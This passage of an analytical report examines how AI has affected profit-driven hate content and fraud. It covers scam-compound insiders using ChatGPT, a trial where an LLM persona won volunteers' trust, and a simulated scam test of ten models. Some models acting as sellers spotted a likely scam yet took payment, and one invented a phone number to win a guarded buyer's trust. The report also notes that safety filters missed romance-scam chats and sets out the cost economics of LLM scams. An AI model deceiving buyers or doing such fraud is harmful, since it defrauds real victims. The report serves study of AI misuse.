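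The man said his English was poor and he hadn't understood the posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism doubted that he could have missed their meaning entirely, but AI evidently let him reach a British audience without fluent English or skill in making videos. The saving on writing was probably less important, since at Musser's average of $0.44 per human-written post, $1,500 a month would pay for about 3,400 posts, or more than 100 a day.

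There were other pages like his. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, worked with the Bureau to trace a network run from Sri Lanka. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes more than 100 Facebook pages and groups, with 1.6 million followers in total, that spread anti-migrant messages in Britain, apparently only for profit. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that the influencer behind the network claims to have earned $300,000. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) describes the network's content as AI-made and quotes him saying he targets "old people" because they dislike immigrants.

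A BBC investigation, reported by Sri Lanka's Daily Mirror (2026), found dozens of linked accounts that shared AI-generated videos of a Britain ruined by immigration. One video on a page run from Sri Lanka had more than 1.3 million views. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* found similar videos aimed at Australians, some with over a million views.

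These cases show that AI-made hate can find a large audience and earn money, but not how much hate AI has added. They also mostly involve video, which costs far more than text to make by hand. Hateful posts can earn money without AI too. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) reports on an investigation which found that Meta had paid prominent neo-Nazi accounts through an invitation-only programme.

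Moderation can end the income, but often only after the posts have spread. Meta deleted the Britain Today accounts when the Bureau's reporters flagged them. By then, the Facebook page had 192,000 followers and its posts had millions of views. New pages can also grow quickly. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) identified 500 Facebook pages that used posts against Muslims and immigrants to draw Americans to websites full of ads. The pages had 2.8 million followers in total, and 242 of the pages were less than a year old.

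Scammers can also use hate text as their opening message. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, in a joint investigation with CNN, found overseas scam networks that used anti-Muslim posts on X to attract followers and then steered them towards fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. The profit formula applies to these networks' hate text as well, because the posts cost little, X delivers them, and the money comes from followers who later pay.

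## What has AI done to fraud since 2023?

By 2025 some large scam operations used LLMs every day, mainly to help human workers write and translate. Tests on volunteers and on simulated buyers suggest that LLMs could take over much of the conversation at low cost. Reported fraud losses have risen steeply, but official figures can't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

### How scam workers use LLMs

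In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a relationship with the victim over weeks of chat, then steers them into a fake investment. This takes a lot of typing, so if cheap machine-written text changes any kind of fraud, it should change this one.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 held more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

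In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and chatted with them from scripts. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered money and talked victims into investing. These figures cover only that division, but insiders from other operations also described junior workers building trust and then handing the victim to a senior colleague.

Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and suggest replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35% described more automated uses, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an LLM running a whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked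 workers were still cheaper than API access.

That seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but whether it does depends on the model's price and what a captive worker costs. Suppose a worker sends 600 messages a day across 30 chats. An LLM doing the same job might need 3,000 tokens of background for each message, or 1.8 million tokens a day. That costs $3.60 at $2 per million tokens and $18 at $10 per million. A worker paid the call-centre wage of $1.80 an hour would cost $21.60 for a 12-hour day, more than either model. A captive worker might cost less than $18 a day, but probably not less than $3.60 once the operation has paid for food, lodging and guards.

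The insiders' claim is therefore plausible for expensive models and doubtful for cheap ones. Gressel and colleagues give no figures for either cost. They report that managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which would have ruled out some of the cheapest. An operation would also have to build and maintain the software around the model, whereas a worker can simply use ChatGPT in a browser.

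Gressel and colleagues found the 34 insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, not by random sampling, so the interviews can't show what share of all scammers use LLMs. The interviews are still good evidence that organised groups had widely adopted LLMs by 2025 and used them to increase their workers' output.

### Can an LLM win a victim's trust?

Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long trial with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. They told each volunteer to expect WhatsApp chats with two people, but one partner was a program that wrote its messages with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program added typing errors, broke up long messages and waited before replying. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

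The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about 10 people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about 4). The volunteers also reported trusting the LLM more and sent it most of their messages.

With so few people, the difference in compliance could be partly luck. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the LLM, and 18% of the time if none of them did.

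The human partners were also weak competition for the LLM. They came from the university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Professional scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their targets. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool.

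The trial shows that in early 2025 an LLM could keep up a false identity for a week and then get a favour from nearly half the people it talked to, but it doesn't show that LLMs are better than real scammers. That success rate may be enough to make a scam profitable, because an LLM costs much less than staff, so the scam can break even while persuading fewer people.

Safeguards would have added little to the cost of these scams. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular filters, including OpenAI's, and no filter flagged any of them. Most of the messages are friendly chat, and the harm becomes visible only when the scammer asks for money.

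### What a simulated scam costs

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a much shorter scam on ten current models. In this advance-fee scam, a seller offers free patio furniture online, asks for a $70 delivery fee, or half of it up front, and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, published the prompts, code and transcripts so that others can check the results.

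Each model played both seller and buyer in 120 conversations, with the buyer given one of four personalities ranging from trusting to guarded. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer sending money in advance.

| Model | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Buyer left, or no clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
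| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 102 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 99 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Nvidia) | 92 | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 90 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 89 | 12 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 78 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 58 | 1 | 55 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 25 | 88 | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

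Grok refused every time. Opus rarely refused but usually offered to take payment on delivery, which protected the buyer as well as a refusal would have. These differences matter for the companies' reputations but do little to stop scammers, because a scammer needs only one model that complies.

The results may overstate how readily the models commit fraud. The seller's instructions didn't mention a scam or that the furniture wouldn't arrive, so a model could treat the job as an ordinary sale. In 133 conversations, however, the seller identified a possible scam and took the money anyway. A criminal could also give the same innocent-looking instructions.

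The 61% does not measure how often real people would pay, because Squire told the buyers that they were in a simulation, that they wanted the furniture, and that they should pay once the seller met certain conditions. The results depended heavily on those conditions. When the seller went along with the task, the three less suspicious buyers paid in 87% to 92% of conversations, compared with 21% for the guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real, findable person. Some models invented that proof. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

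The cost figures are more useful. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. That includes the buyer's side, which a scammer wouldn't pay for. A scammer who spent 1.5 cents per conversation and collected $35 from each victim would cover the cost of the model if only one person in 2,300 paid. Half of the successful scams in the test ended by the third turn, and real buyers might take longer to persuade.

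If each conversation instead cost $0.10, Kang and colleagues' lower estimate for a human-written email, the scammer would need one person in 350 to pay. That is still a low rate, so the chat may never have been the main constraint on this kind of scam. A scammer also needs convincing listings, accounts that the marketplace doesn't delete and a way to move the money, none of which Squire tested.

### Phishing trials and the share of AI-written email

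LLMs matched skilled phishers in the trial that Heiding and colleagues first reported in 2024, but not in the larger trial by Czybik and colleagues. Differences in the models, the skilled phishers or the recipients could explain the conflicting results, so it remains unclear whether LLMs generally match skilled phishers.

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on LLM-written phishing, cites an industry report of click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing operations, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues found the same percentages in a trial with 101 volunteers. If the report's figures come from that trial, they describe an experiment by researchers rather than the performance of criminals.

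Chen and colleagues also cite an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. Their introduction doesn't explain how the emails were selected or how AI use was detected. Detection errors alone probably wouldn't overturn the finding that AI use is common. If the detector caught every AI-written email and wrongly flagged half of the human-written ones, the true share would still be about 65%.

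Deciding what counts as a sign of AI use is a bigger problem. An email that a person wrote and an LLM translated might count, although it would save much less labour than one that an LLM wrote from scratch. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since a security company's customers may receive different emails from everyone else.

Even an accurate figure for the share of scam emails written with LLMs wouldn't show whether LLMs had increased fraud. If scammers used them to rewrite emails they would have sent anyway, the share could reach 100% without any more victims.

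### More scams that start a conversation

If LLMs make conversation cheaper, scams that depend on conversation should grow faster than those that rely on a single message. Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, found this pattern in 175,430 scam messages and chats that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams seeking a reply, such as romance approaches and "wrong number" texts, grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams seeking a click on a link.

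It is hard to attribute the difference to LLMs, because those growth rates include more than two years before ChatGPT. The 2020 figures also start in June, which exaggerates the growth of both kinds. Lu and colleagues accept that part of the rise may come from more people reporting scams, and people may be more likely to post a strange conversation than another fake parcel notice. The study didn't test whether an LLM had written any of the messages.

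Lu and colleagues also found that scammers were still reusing text. Fake delivery notices were nearly identical, differing mainly in the courier's name. The most rigid scripts made up less than 5% of the messages, but their continued use suggests that some scammers see little benefit in paying even a fraction of a cent to vary a text that already works.

### Reported losses

The US government publishes two main sets of figures on fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and from other organisations. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints about internet crime, and fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses reported. The two totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI.

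The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, puts reported fraud losses in 2025 at $15.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives losses of $20.9 billion. The table's FTC figure for 2020 is calculated from the agency's statement that losses have risen nearly 430% since then.

| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
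| 2020 | about $3.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | over $12 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

Fraud losses grew faster before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 than they have since. The FBI's total grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Growth in the FTC's total slowed even more, from roughly 70% a year to 20%. Growth picked up again in both series after 2023, as LLM use spread through scam operations, so AI may have had an effect. But something else was driving losses up before scammers had ChatGPT, and it may still be doing so.

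The FTC attributes the rise largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose about 15% and losses rose about 30%. This looks more like the result of scams that take a lot from each person than of cheaper mass emails, which would mainly add victims. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses in 2025.

Changes in reporting can also change the totals. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share rose to 6%, complaints would rise by a quarter even if fraud did not increase. In the FBI's figures, for example, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The eightfold rise in 2024 is more likely to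 reflect a change in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI classifies it, than eight times as much phishing.

### How much of it involved AI

In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints as AI-related, 2% of the total. Losses from these complaints came to $893 million, 4% of all losses. The FBI's report gives no trend, because its comparison for older victims lists the AI label as not captured in 2023 and 2024.

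The label means only that a complaint refers to AI. It misses victims who didn't know they were chatting with an LLM, and well-written text gives them little reason to suspect one. It can also include people who wrongly blamed AI, or who lost money on a fake "AI trading" product sold by a person. Cloned voices and fake celebrity videos count too, although they have nothing to do with the cost of generating text.

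AI-related investment scams accounted for $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the numbers would be the same if most investment scams used no AI.

Citations of the FBI's figures also sometimes misstate what was counted. Chen and colleagues write that phishing involving LLMs was associated with over $10.3 million in losses in 2025. The figure matches the FBI's $10.28 million for phishing and spoofing complaints that mention AI, a category that includes phone calls and doesn't require an LLM.

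If a security company found that scammers who use AI make higher profits than those who don't, the difference could be due to the size of the groups. Large, well-funded groups can hire AI specialists, as some of those that Gressel and colleagues studied did, and they probably earned more than small groups before they adopted LLMs.

The interviews suggest that the FBI's label misses much of the fraud that involves AI. Fake cryptocurrency investments cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. If those workers used ChatGPT as routinely as the 34 insiders did, AI played some part in most of those losses. But these groups were already running the same scams from scripts, so AI added only whatever they would not have stolen with scripts alone.
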